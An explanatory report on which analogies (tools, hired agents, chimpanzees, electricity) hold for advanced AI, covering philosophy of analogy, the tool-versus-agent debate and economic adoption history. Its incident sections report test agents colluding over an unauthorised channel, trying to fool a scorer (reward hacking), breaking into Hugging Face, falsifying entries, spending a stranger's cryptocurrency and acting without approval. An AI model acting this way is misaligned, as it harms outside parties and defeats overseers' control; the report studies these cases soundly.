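# Which analogies from tools, hired agents, markets and human behaviour hold for advanced AI

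## How an argument from analogy works and how to check one

An analogy compares two things, or two systems of things, based on ways they are alike. People rely heavily on analogies to predict how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will behave and how it will affect wages, companies and governments, because they cannot yet observe the systems they most want to know about. They compare AI with tools, employees, corporations, markets, animals and children. These comparisons often conflict, so choosing one early may determine the conclusion a person reaches.

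Two comparisons from one podcast interview lead to opposite conclusions about whether AI is dangerous. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, compared AI to a baby chimpanzee that people raise at home. Even if the animal is charming and its owners are careful, its nature differs from theirs, and as an adult it could maul them. She and the host, Rob Wiblin, also described how they thought people who don't worry about AI picture it, as a map application such as Google Maps. Engineers designed it to do a job, it does that job, and no such tool has ever run out of control. Barnett (2024) quotes the exchange in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* and objects to both comparisons.

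Both have the same form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives in three lines. A case S (the source) resembles another case T (the target) in certain known respects. S has some further feature Q. Therefore T also has Q, or something close to it. In Cotra's comparison, the chimpanzee is the source, advanced AI is the target, and Q is a danger that appears only at maturity. The similarities give the conclusion some support but don't prove it, and the difficulty is to work out how much support they give.

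### The target: language models, training, agents and AGI

A language model is an AI system that developers first train on large amounts of text to continue a passage, then train further to answer questions and carry out instructions. ChatGPT and Claude both run on language models. By 2026 people were using them for argument as well as for routine text. For example, AgentMa (2026) notes at the top of *But AI is Different*, a blog essay on AI forecasting published in May, that Claude helped with the post.

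Training is the automatic adjustment of a model's internal numbers until its outputs score well on some measure. Developers choose the data, the measure and the general design, but nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. Cotra rejected the map comparison for this reason, since programmers decided what Google Maps should do and then wrote code to match. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, explain why this difference is fundamental. Older AI programs relied on rules that people could state, and they worked well in subjects with clear rules. But people know many things they cannot put into rules, such as how to recognise a face or phrase a sentence. Networks with many layers learn such things from examples. In principle, one could rewrite a common type of network as a list of simple rules, but the list grows exponentially with the number of layers, so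 no engineer could read it.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human input between steps. A language model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and let it act, read the result and act again. An agent asked to repair a faulty program can open the files, change a line, run the tests, read the error messages and try something else. Economists use "agent" in an older sense, for a person or firm that acts on someone else's behalf, which this report calls a "hired agent".

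Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Some definitions require the ability of a typical adult and others that of a leading professional, so two people can agree on what a particular system can do but disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability in most fields. Many comparisons are about AGI or superintelligence, but the evidence for them comes from existing systems. A comparison that holds for a language model answering questions may fail for a superintelligence, or vice versa.

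### Why counting similarities is not enough

Logic textbooks commonly advise that an analogy grows stronger with each similarity and weaker with each difference. John Stuart Mill held something close to this, that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. The exception for irrelevant resemblances is the most important part. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but the shared logical properties give no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

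In 1921 John Maynard Keynes named the parts of an argument from analogy. The known similarities between the source and the target are the positive analogy, and the known differences are the negative analogy. Features of the source that the target may or may not share are the neutral analogy. The feature that the arguer wants to conclude the target shares is the hypothetical analogy. For example, Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, rotate on an axis and in several cases have moons. Those similarities are the positive analogy, and life is the hypothetical analogy.

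Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, put these parts into a table in 1966, with a column for the source and a column for the target. Horizontal relations are similarities between the two, and vertical relations are causes and other connections within each column. Reid could list many similarities, but he could say little about which properties of a planet bring life about, and Mill seems to have rejected the argument for that reason. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal. She also ruled out any analogy in which an essential property of the source had turned out to be missing from the target. Physicists had built the theory of heat conduction on a comparison with flowing fluid, and on her view the comparison became unacceptable once they learned that heat, unlike fluid, can be created and destroyed.

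Both conditions are a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and guessed in 1749 that lightning would also be drawn to pointed metal. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth, but his guess was still worth testing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that which properties are essential depends on the conclusion. For example, comparing heat to a fluid works for calculating how heat spreads along a metal bar, but not for inferring that the total quantity of heat never changes.

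Paul Bartha's account, published in 2010, keeps Hesse's table and starts from the vertical column. He sets two requirements:

- There must be a clear connection, in the source, between the known similarities and the feature that the arguer wants to infer. The connection may be a cause, a proof, a function or a strong correlation, but the arguer has to state it.
- There must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it.

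In negligence law, for example, the House of Lords in 1932 held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The maker could foresee that carelessness might cause harm, and the drinker had no chance to inspect the contents. Nine years later a court extended the principle to engineers whose negligent repair had caused a lift to collapse. Lifts and ginger beer have almost nothing in common, but the same reasons for liability applied. They did not apply to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of its defects. The principle depended on the injured person having had no chance to inspect, so this one difference defeated the argument. A difference that matters to the conclusion is called a disanalogy.

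A structural match can also mislead. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, however unlike the elements are. An AI can therefore be analogous to an employee even though one is made of silicon and the other of flesh. But a closer match doesn't always make the conclusion more likely. For example, someone might argue from microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes to life on Mars. Present-day Mars matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but it is less likely to support life, because the extra similarity is cold, which works against living things.

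Bartha's second requirement, "no known difference", is easiest to satisfy when little is known, and this weakness matters a good deal for AI. Someone who knows nothing about how language models work will know of no difference that undermines comparing one to a parrot or a genie. A successful analogy therefore often shows only that an idea deserves investigation, not that it is probable. Franklin understood this and ended his list with a call for the experiment.

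In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton goes further and denies that any general scheme can sort good analogies from bad. Astronomers once inferred from dark depressions on the moon that it had seas, and physicists inferred that an "ether" carries light because sound and water waves travel through a medium. Both inferences rested on plausible causal links, but both were wrong. Norton thinks a good analogy depends on a fact that covers both the source and the target. Galileo could infer lunar mountains from points of light beyond the sunlit part of the moon because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. A weakness of this account is that people often disagree about the covering fact itself. There is not yet an agreed general law that covers both chimpanzees and language models. Norton's advice to look for the covering fact and treat its absence as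 a warning is still sound for anyone arguing about AI.

### An example: learning machines and companies

LaCroix and Bengio apply this apparatus openly, which few writers on AI do. They also reverse the usual direction. Machine-learning systems are their source and economic entities, such as companies, are their target. In shortened form their table looks like this:

| | Machine-learning systems (source) | Economic entities (target) |
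|---|---|---|
| Shared | They seek a reward, under constraints | They seek profit or another reward, under constraints that include law |
| Shared | Their actions should ideally benefit society | Their actions should ideally benefit society |
| Shared | Designers cannot write a reward that covers everything they care about | Parties cannot write a contract that covers everything they care about |
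| Inferred | Implicit specifications work better than explicit rules | Implicit specifications would work better than explicit rules |

An explicit specification lists precise rules, while an implicit one states a general aim or principle and leaves open how to meet it. Regulators should therefore rely more on broad principles, which people interpret with judgement, and less on detailed rules.

The vertical connection comes from the paper's account of optimisation. When a system maximises a quantity under constraints, the best solution often lies on the edge of what the constraints allow. In linear problems that have a finite best value, there is always a best solution at a corner of the permitted region. LaCroix and Bengio concede that this does not hold for every problem, and for companies they instead offer a thought experiment in which a law disappears. If a profit-maximising firm would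 then earn more, it was already operating at that law's limit. Large firms' lobbying against particular laws suggests that this is often the case. When a system operates at a limit, a small error in drawing that limit produces harmful conduct. Such errors are likely because moral conduct is as hard to reduce to rules as face recognition.

So the argument at least partly meets Bartha's first requirement. The connection explains well why explicit rules fail, but less well why implicit ones should succeed outside a computer. A network learns an unstated pattern because training corrects it automatically over a very large number of examples. A court applying a principle such as fair dealing sees few cases, sees them late, and hears from company lawyers with a strong incentive to contest its interpretation. LaCroix and Bengio acknowledge that such principles need human judgement to enforce, and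 that they have listed no negative analogy, meaning the differences between the two domains. They call their argument strong on the textbook criteria. By Bartha's criteria, it makes regulation by principle worth studying, and the study would have to begin by listing those differences.

### Barnett's case against AI analogies

Most comparisons in the AI debate have much less support than that one. Barnett collected ten from well-known figures, who had likened AI to things such as a superior alien species, an octopus, an engineered virus, nuclear weapons and a sorcerer's spell. He complains that these comparisons give listeners a detailed picture of how AI will behave without a model to justify it.

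Barnett separates three uses of analogy. The first is to explain an unfamiliar concept, and the second is to put a picture in someone's head. He accepts both but denies that either is an argument. The third is to offer the source as one member of a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose frequencies serve as a forecast. That can be an argument, but a weak one until somebody has searched for all the relevant cases, including those that point the other way.

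Barnett's charge that Cotra chose her analogy selectively follows from this. He asks why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. People raise both, and both have minds that differ from ours, but listeners more readily imagine the chimpanzee turning on its owner. The chimpanzee is enough to show that a well-raised creature could be dangerous. To show that AI is likely to be dangerous, Cotra needed a reason to think that AI resembles chimpanzees more than dogs in whatever makes chimpanzees dangerous. Barnett makes the same complaint about comparing AI training to human evolution, because he thinks learning within a single lifetime is an equally natural comparison.

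One of several readers who objected to the post pointed out that Barnett had called his own expectation a "straightforward extrapolation" of trends in 2024, without giving an explicit model of how those trends would continue. He expected people to shape AI systems for human roles, and the systems to live among us as helpers and companions. Extending a trend assumes that the future will resemble the past in the relevant way, so the reader argued that the extrapolation was also an analogy. This seems right, but it damages Barnett's position less than it may appear to, because he had labelled the passage a picture rather than an argument, and a trend at least comes with data that later data can contradict.

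Another reply was that analogies locate disagreements quickly. If one person compares AI to a chimpanzee and another compares it to a map application, they learn within a minute that they disagree about whether AI could have dispositions its makers never chose. A different reader defended the interview because Cotra and Wiblin had set two pictures side by side, which is a sensible guard against bias. Barnett answered that the map application poorly represents what informed optimists believe, and that people who use analogies as arguments should look for the most plausible and natural ones. His objections still allow analogies to be useful at the start of an argument, but the detailed claims about AI have to come from somewhere else.

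### When "AI is different" is a fair reply

The opposite complaint is that people reject analogies too easily. AgentMa's example is that humans have kept coerced populations under control for millennia, so perhaps they can control AI. The usual reply is that enslaved people had broadly human goals and limited power, whereas a superintelligence would be far more capable. AgentMa thinks this kind of reply can be used to dismiss any precedent. *But AI is Different* lists three moves that make the reply immune to evidence. The speaker places superintelligence outside every sample of past cases, assumes that enough intelligence overcomes any obstacle, or describes the future system so loosely that it can differ in whatever way the argument needs. According to the essay, this immunity is why people who share the same facts still put the risk as far apart as 0.01 and 0.5.

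The complaint is fair against anyone who says only that AI is different. On Bartha's account, a critic who wants to set a precedent aside has to name the connection that produced the result in the source and show that AI lacks something this connection depends on. Cotra's remark about Google Maps meets this test. Google Maps keeps to its job because programmers wrote its behaviour, nobody writes a language model's behaviour in that way, and anyone can check both facts today. One reader of AgentMa's essay gave another example. Electricity, television and telephones never automated all mental work, but this is weak evidence about AI because there was never a clear way they could have done so.

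The analogy between controlling prisoners and controlling AI is harder to check. Coercion depends, among other things, on guards who can see what prisoners are doing and on threats that prisoners fear. Researchers can investigate the objection that people cannot follow what a fast and skilled AI system is doing, because it challenges the first of these conditions, but "It would find a way round" gives them no specific condition to investigate. Even a good disanalogy only removes the support that the precedent gave, so showing that prisons are a poor guide to AI does not show that AI will escape control.

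The same burden falls on people who say AI is a technology like any other. The journalist Derek Thompson argued in 2026 that the most urgent disputes over AI policy are fundamentally about how normal AI is. He observes that cars also changed the world, but they did not turn themselves into fighter jets. Calling AI normal implies that whatever kept earlier technologies manageable will work again, and people who claim this need to explain the mechanism as much as people who deny it do.

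### What comparisons do to law and policy

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas identifies 55 analogies for AI in expert, political and public debate, without claiming to have found them all. He sorts them into five groups: what AI is (a brain, an alien, a trick), how it works (an optimisation process, a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (as a tool, an animal, a slave, our creation), what people use it for (a weapon, an adviser, a substitute for labour) and what side effects it has (a pollutant, a source of unforeseen catastrophe). The choice of analogy affects which problems officials focus on. If they think of AI as a product, product-safety law seems to fit, but it may miss risks that arise during development.

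According to Maas, comparisons influence which technologies attract engineers and money, which academic fields study the results, which problems reach the political agenda, how officials frame their options, and how legislators and judges treat the technology. For over a decade the US military described "cyberspace" as a domain of conflict like land or sea, and that framing supported the creation of US Cyber Command. In copyright suits against the makers of image generators, plaintiffs called the systems collage tools that store compressed copies of artists' work, a description that supports a finding of infringement. Others answered that the systems store no such copies and are more like an inspector who measures every painting, which weakens the case for infringement.

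An analogy's influence has limits. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which most people favoured law-and-order policies, whether they had read about crime as a "beast" or as a "virus". The majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which gave more weight to measures like those used in public health.

Maas also holds that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That is a reasonable view for a legislator who has to choose a category for a new thing, but it does not extend to predictions, which can be false. For example, a comparison can lead someone to the wrong answer about whether AI systems will keep to the tasks that people give them.

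### Four questions for any comparison

Maas suggests asking which features of AI a metaphor highlights, which it hides, and what other metaphors were available. These questions are useful for studying rhetoric and regulation. Four other questions follow from the philosophers' account, and they apply when someone offers a comparison as a reason to expect something of AI.

1. What mechanism makes the source behave as it does? A map application keeps to its job because programmers wrote its procedures and can correct them. A chimpanzee becomes dangerous because it grows strong and has inherited dispositions that a kind upbringing does not remove.
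2. What conditions does that mechanism need? The map application needs somebody who specified the behaviour and can read the specification. The chimpanzee needs a source of dispositions that its keepers do not control.
3. Does AI meet those conditions? A language model fails the first, since it gets its behaviour from training. Whether training can give a model lasting aims that its developers did not intend is a much harder matter, and the answer may differ between a model that only answers questions and an agent that acts for days.
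4. What evidence bears on this? Experiments on existing systems count, and so does the record of what those systems have done in use. On the map application there is already some evidence, in the mathematics of how many rules it would take to write a network out. The injuries that adult chimpanzees inflict are evidence about chimpanzees.

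## Tools: does an AI only do what its user directs?

Many people think of AI as a tool. A hammer, a spreadsheet or a map application does the job that somebody uses it for, and when the result is bad, people look for the fault in the user or the manufacturer. If AI is like this, it will bring faulty products and careless use, but no system will do something that nobody asked for. Four properties make ordinary tools predictable in this way:

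1. Designers planned the tool's function part by part, so an engineer can explain what each part is for.
2. The tool acts only when somebody uses it.
3. It does not choose intermediate steps. The user picks them, or the designer fixed them in advance.
4. Its failures are local and easy to trace. A broken drill ruins one hole, and a mechanic can find the worn part.

Few tools have all four perfectly. A thermostat starts a boiler while the household is asleep, and programmers can spend weeks hunting for one fault in a large program. But when a tool comes close, people can infer what it will do from what its user wants done. Ten years before ChatGPT, people were arguing about whether advanced AI would be like this, and their main example was the map application that Cotra later used.

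### Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected advanced AI to pursue goals and worked on making those goals safe for humanity. In a part of his critique that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he accused the institute of neglecting a safer kind of AI, which would work like Google Maps. Google Maps scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. The program has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't trying to achieve anything.

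Karnofsky illustrated the difference between a tool and an agent with two short programs. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Programmers can replace "execute" with "report" wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it. Nearly all software could already run this way, so Karnofsky thought that a tool should be the default picture of AGI. People would get better-than-human advice and still make the decisions.

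He expected the objection that somebody would build agents anyway, to get ahead of rivals. He thought this risk called for security measures against reckless people, and that a theory of friendly goals would not help, because a reckless programmer would not stop to use it.

According to a summary on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, replied that tool AI would be about as hard to specify and make safe as AI that acts as an agent. He thought the word "report" hid most of the difficulty. If a player asks a chess program why it recommends a move, the full answer is a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a cancer cure, no person can check unaided that the protein will fold as predicted. Users would have to take such answers on faith, or designers would have to require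 explanations that people find convincing. In the second case, the AI would already be choosing actions for their effect on the world, because it would select explanations by their effect on the listener.

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's account of ordinary software. Factory robots, high-frequency trading programs and cars' stability control all act without waiting for a person to approve each action. People notice the programs that consult them and overlook the rest. Anyone could check these examples in 2012, and they badly weaken the claim that software naturally develops towards giving advice.

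### Why tools may not stay tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that AI agents will be cheaper and more intelligent than AI tools.

Gwern's economic argument is that waiting for people slows a system down. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes over each decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. More generally, if people take up a fraction h of the time, automating everything else speeds the process up by at most a factor of 1/h. The owner therefore gains more from removing the person as the machine improves. The human role shrank in "advanced chess", where people play with computer help. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly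 prepare openings. Customers also prefer results to advice. A traveller, for example, wants to arrive and doesn't care about the route for its own sake. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow this shift, but expects the pressure to remove people to persist.

The learning argument is that systems learn better when they can act. They can choose which examples to study, how long to work on a hard question, when to consult a database and which experiment to run next. Statisticians get a similar benefit from trials they can stop as soon as the results are clear, often after a fraction of the cases a fixed design needs. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer.

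The economic argument is the stronger one. Many of the "actions" in the learning argument take place inside the computation, as when a network gives more weight to one part of a sentence, and a system can do that without any power to act in the outside world. Language models also gained most of their general knowledge passively, from existing text. Developers later added a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. So Gwern was right about how companies would produce capable agents, but passive learning went further than the essay suggests.

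In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, reaches a similar conclusion with an argument that doesn't depend on competition. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most capable thing its owner has. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan. The steps might include copying the software into another design, or leading people to consult the AI constantly and always follow its advice.

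One reader objected that a tool told to produce a plan and then stop would stop. It would, but the instruction limits only how long the tool runs, and somebody may still carry out a plan that creates an agent. It is harder to say how far this toy example applies to real systems, a question that a reply in the same discussion acknowledged. Developers ended up building agents because customers wanted them, much as Gwern had expected, and not because a machine suggested it.

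### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) describes a large collection of AI services that each do a bounded job, including developing new services. He rejects an assumption shared by most of this debate, that general intelligence has to sit in a single system. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* puts his question as whether future AI might look a lot like current AI, but better. His main example is translation. A translation system could draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but each job begins with one text and ends with another. Gathering resources or protecting itself would not improve its translations, so making the system more intelligent gives it no reason to do either.

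Drexler accepts that the inner workings of trained networks may remain unreadable. He relies instead on controlling what information a component receives, how much compute it has, which channels it can use and whether it can change after release. His answer to Yudkowsky's worry about persuasive reports is that developers can score an adviser on how well a plan would work if the client adopted it, so that persuading the client does not raise the score. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are too appealing.

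His model allows for agents that carry out set tasks, but he thought a general agent that keeps rewriting itself would offer "no compelling value". Companies have since moved further from his picture than he expected, because they sell the same general-purpose model for translation, programming and most other tasks. They still try to confine each job to a separate session with limited access. Whether this makes AI behave like a tool depends on whether the limits hold.

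### Scoring the 2012 prediction

In 2023 a LessWrong user asked in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* who had been right. One commenter gave Karnofsky credit for partly foreseeing systems like ChatGPT, but thought Gwern was winning because people were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could. Another commenter pointed to a weak prediction on Yudkowsky's side. In 2017 Nate Soares, of Yudkowsky's institute, had explained how hard it would be to tell a general AI to fill a cauldron without the AI flooding the room or resisting being switched off, but ChatGPT took most requests in their ordinary sense.

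A draw was a fair result at the time. Karnofsky had been right that a system far more general than any map application could work by answering questions. But he was also forecasting what people would build, and that forecast has done badly since. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that argues against the tool view, lists companies' announcements from 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected agents to "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft, Google and xAI promoted their own agents.

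The length of the tasks has grown too. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. A system's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026 METR put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

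A system fails half its attempts at the stated length, and the hours measure how long the task takes a person, so these figures do not show how long an agent can safely run alone. METR lowered its values for recent models by up to 20% after a correction in March, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The trend still matters for the comparison with tools, because a user can picture most of the steps in three minutes of work but usually can't when handing over several hours of it. The system then has to choose the steps.

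### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the event a "warning shot" and describes dangerous actions that no human directed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined part of the incident for METR and the safety group Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information.

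The agents were taking a test of hacking ability in which each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI intended them to work alone and without internet access, and ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

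About 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They soon worked out how to produce the codes without doing the tasks. But they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, although Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the codes were obtained, so the agents gained nothing from all this effort.

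The incident tests each of the four properties. Agents chose the intermediate steps, and OpenAI had built them to do so, because a hacking test that laid out every step would measure very little. Some noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused. OpenAI had started every agent, so the rule that a tool acts only when somebody uses it held in a narrow sense. But one launch led to days of activity, and agents also directed one another. One agent paused over an action it had described as unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

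The failure was not local, and it was hard to trace. An OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the staff who led the response to a related outage in July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI linked the breach to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. Wijk and colleagues then had to examine more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries, though only in small trials. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including which training caused it, could take weeks or months.

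Nobody designed the behaviour either. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced them. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the comparison between learning machines and companies, suggested a likely cause in an essay quoted in Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. When a scoring program fails to detect a successful cheat, it rewards the cheat and makes it more likely next time. This is called reward hacking, and employers who pay by results face the same problem.

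Other cases followed the same pattern. According to Financiarul, OpenAI's public list had reached 19 incidents by October 2026, and most had come to light months after they happened. In one, a model found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something it needed for its task. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission, then treated the wallet as usable because the details were public. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations that its models may have affected. Google, Meta and Anthropic also acknowledged unauthorised access during tests, which they blamed on test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet. These counts show that the behaviour occurs at several companies, but not how often, because they leave out the runs in which agents kept to their tasks.

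### What the tool view gets right

Most use of AI still starts with a person's request, and much of it ends with a draft or an answer that the person can throw away. Karnofsky's description remains accurate for this kind of use. People also made the choices that led to the worst incidents. OpenAI ran the July test without the protections it gives its customers, and did not monitor the agents' reasoning as it did in much of its other work. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in normal use, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI made this measurement itself, after the event, but the result suggests that the setting people put a model in matters a great deal, as people who see AI as a normal technology would expect.

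Calling an agent "rogue" can distract from such choices. In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer to an internal forum without his approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive data they had no permission to view. According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, the company replied that the agent had only given an answer and that the employee should have checked it. Meta had a point about the checking, but the agent also acted when it posted without approval, which a map application would not have done.

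Approval prompts are meant to keep Karnofsky's "report" step in products that can also execute, but they work only while people use them. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* describes a technology reviewer, Matt Robb, who let Meta's Muse agent sell a keyboard for him. He had set its permission to "Always" but assumed it would still ask him about offers. Muse accepted $600 and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb was responsible for the setting and Meta for how clearly the prompt explained it, and neither could blame the software. But Gwern predicted that users would make Robb's choice, because an agent that keeps asking saves them less time.

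### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio wants to design an AI for which the tool comparison holds. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would weigh those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities to show how uncertain each answer was. Bengio and his colleagues think models acquire unwanted goals because current training teaches them to imitate or please people.

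Karnofsky assumed that programmers could find the point in the code where planning ends and execution begins. A trained network has no such point, so the Scientist AI would have to be free of goals from the start. Even then, anyone could turn it into an agent with very little extra work by asking it which action would best achieve some aim and connecting the answer to a program that carries it out. Economic pressure to build agents would also remain, because a company that sold only answers would compete with companies that sold finished work.

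The proposal partly deals with this by using the Scientist AI as a check on other AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the estimate was too high. This seems more promising than hoping companies will give up agents. But the 2025 paper presents a design, and does not demonstrate that a system without goals can become capable enough to judge the most capable agents.

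### Which property fails first

The tool analogy first fails at design, because people design a tool part by part, whereas a model's workings form during training. This is true of a chatbot as much as of an agent, before anyone has used either. On its own, this does limited harm. Nobody can read the workings of a neural translation program either, but it returns a text and stops. The danger is greater when developers let a model choose its own steps, because the user then specifies only the goal and has to rely on dispositions that nobody wrote down. Failures become harder to contain and trace as tasks grow longer and more agents work at once.

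The idea that tools act only when somebody uses them has held up best. People started the agents in the incidents above and gave them their tasks, so it still makes sense to ask who launched a system, what access they gave it and who could have stopped it. But it is no longer safe to assume that a harmless request will lead to harmless steps. Mint reports that in one of the cases OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, a model researching public statistics entered non-public parts of an Australian government service.

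## Electricity and computers: how fast a new technology changes an economy

AI can do little to an economy until people use it, and earlier technologies took decades to be widely adopted. Economists often compare AI with electricity and computers for this reason. Both are general-purpose technologies, which keep improving and can be used in many industries. If AI spreads as slowly as they did, workers and governments will have time to adjust even while the models improve quickly.

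The comparison depends on a sequence of four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, early users try the products within their old routines, and finally organisations rearrange their work around the technology. In slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives language models as an example of a method, an AI code editor as a product, and people who make simple apps for themselves as early users. The largest gains usually come only after the reorganisation, and the electric motor is the standard example of this delay.

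### How the electric motor changed factories

In most nineteenth-century factories, a water wheel or steam engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes three drawbacks. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running. A breakdown could stop a whole room or even the whole factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

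American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. They began by replacing the steam engine and changing nothing else. By 1895, a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, got its power from a dam upriver, but its looms stood in the same places as before. A professor who visited that year found electric motors in the basement, near the engines they had replaced, turning the same shafts. One motor drove 1,200 looms.

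Some owners then tried "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines. The big change came with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. Walls no longer had to hold up heavy shafts, so builders could build lighter, single-storey factories, and materials moved through them faster.

The economic historian Paul David used this history to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. According to David (1990), electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899, and only 3% of homes had electric light. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, put the motors' share of factory power at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

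The delay had two causes that a better motor would not have removed. The main one was that the old factories still worked, so an owner with a sound building full of shafts would have lost money by scrapping it. The other was that electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when large regional power companies expanded. They could expand partly because political changes had freed them from regulation by individual towns.

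The gains were large when they came. In figures that Devine reprints, manufacturing output per work hour rose by about 28% in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. Electricity wasn't the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and kept their workers longer. David and Wright think the surge came from these changes and the new factories together, so even this famous case doesn't show how much one technology did by itself.

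In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David answered that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, but it slowed again about a decade later, so computers followed the pattern less closely than motors had.

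### The adoption curve

A simple formula describes this kind of history fairly well. Adoption starts slowly because few people have the technology for others to copy. It speeds up as users multiply, then slows again as non-users run out. If a is the share that has adopted, the logistic curve assumes that a grows at the rate r × a × (1 − a). The solution is

a(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where t is the year, t₀ is the year in which adoption reaches half, and r sets the speed.

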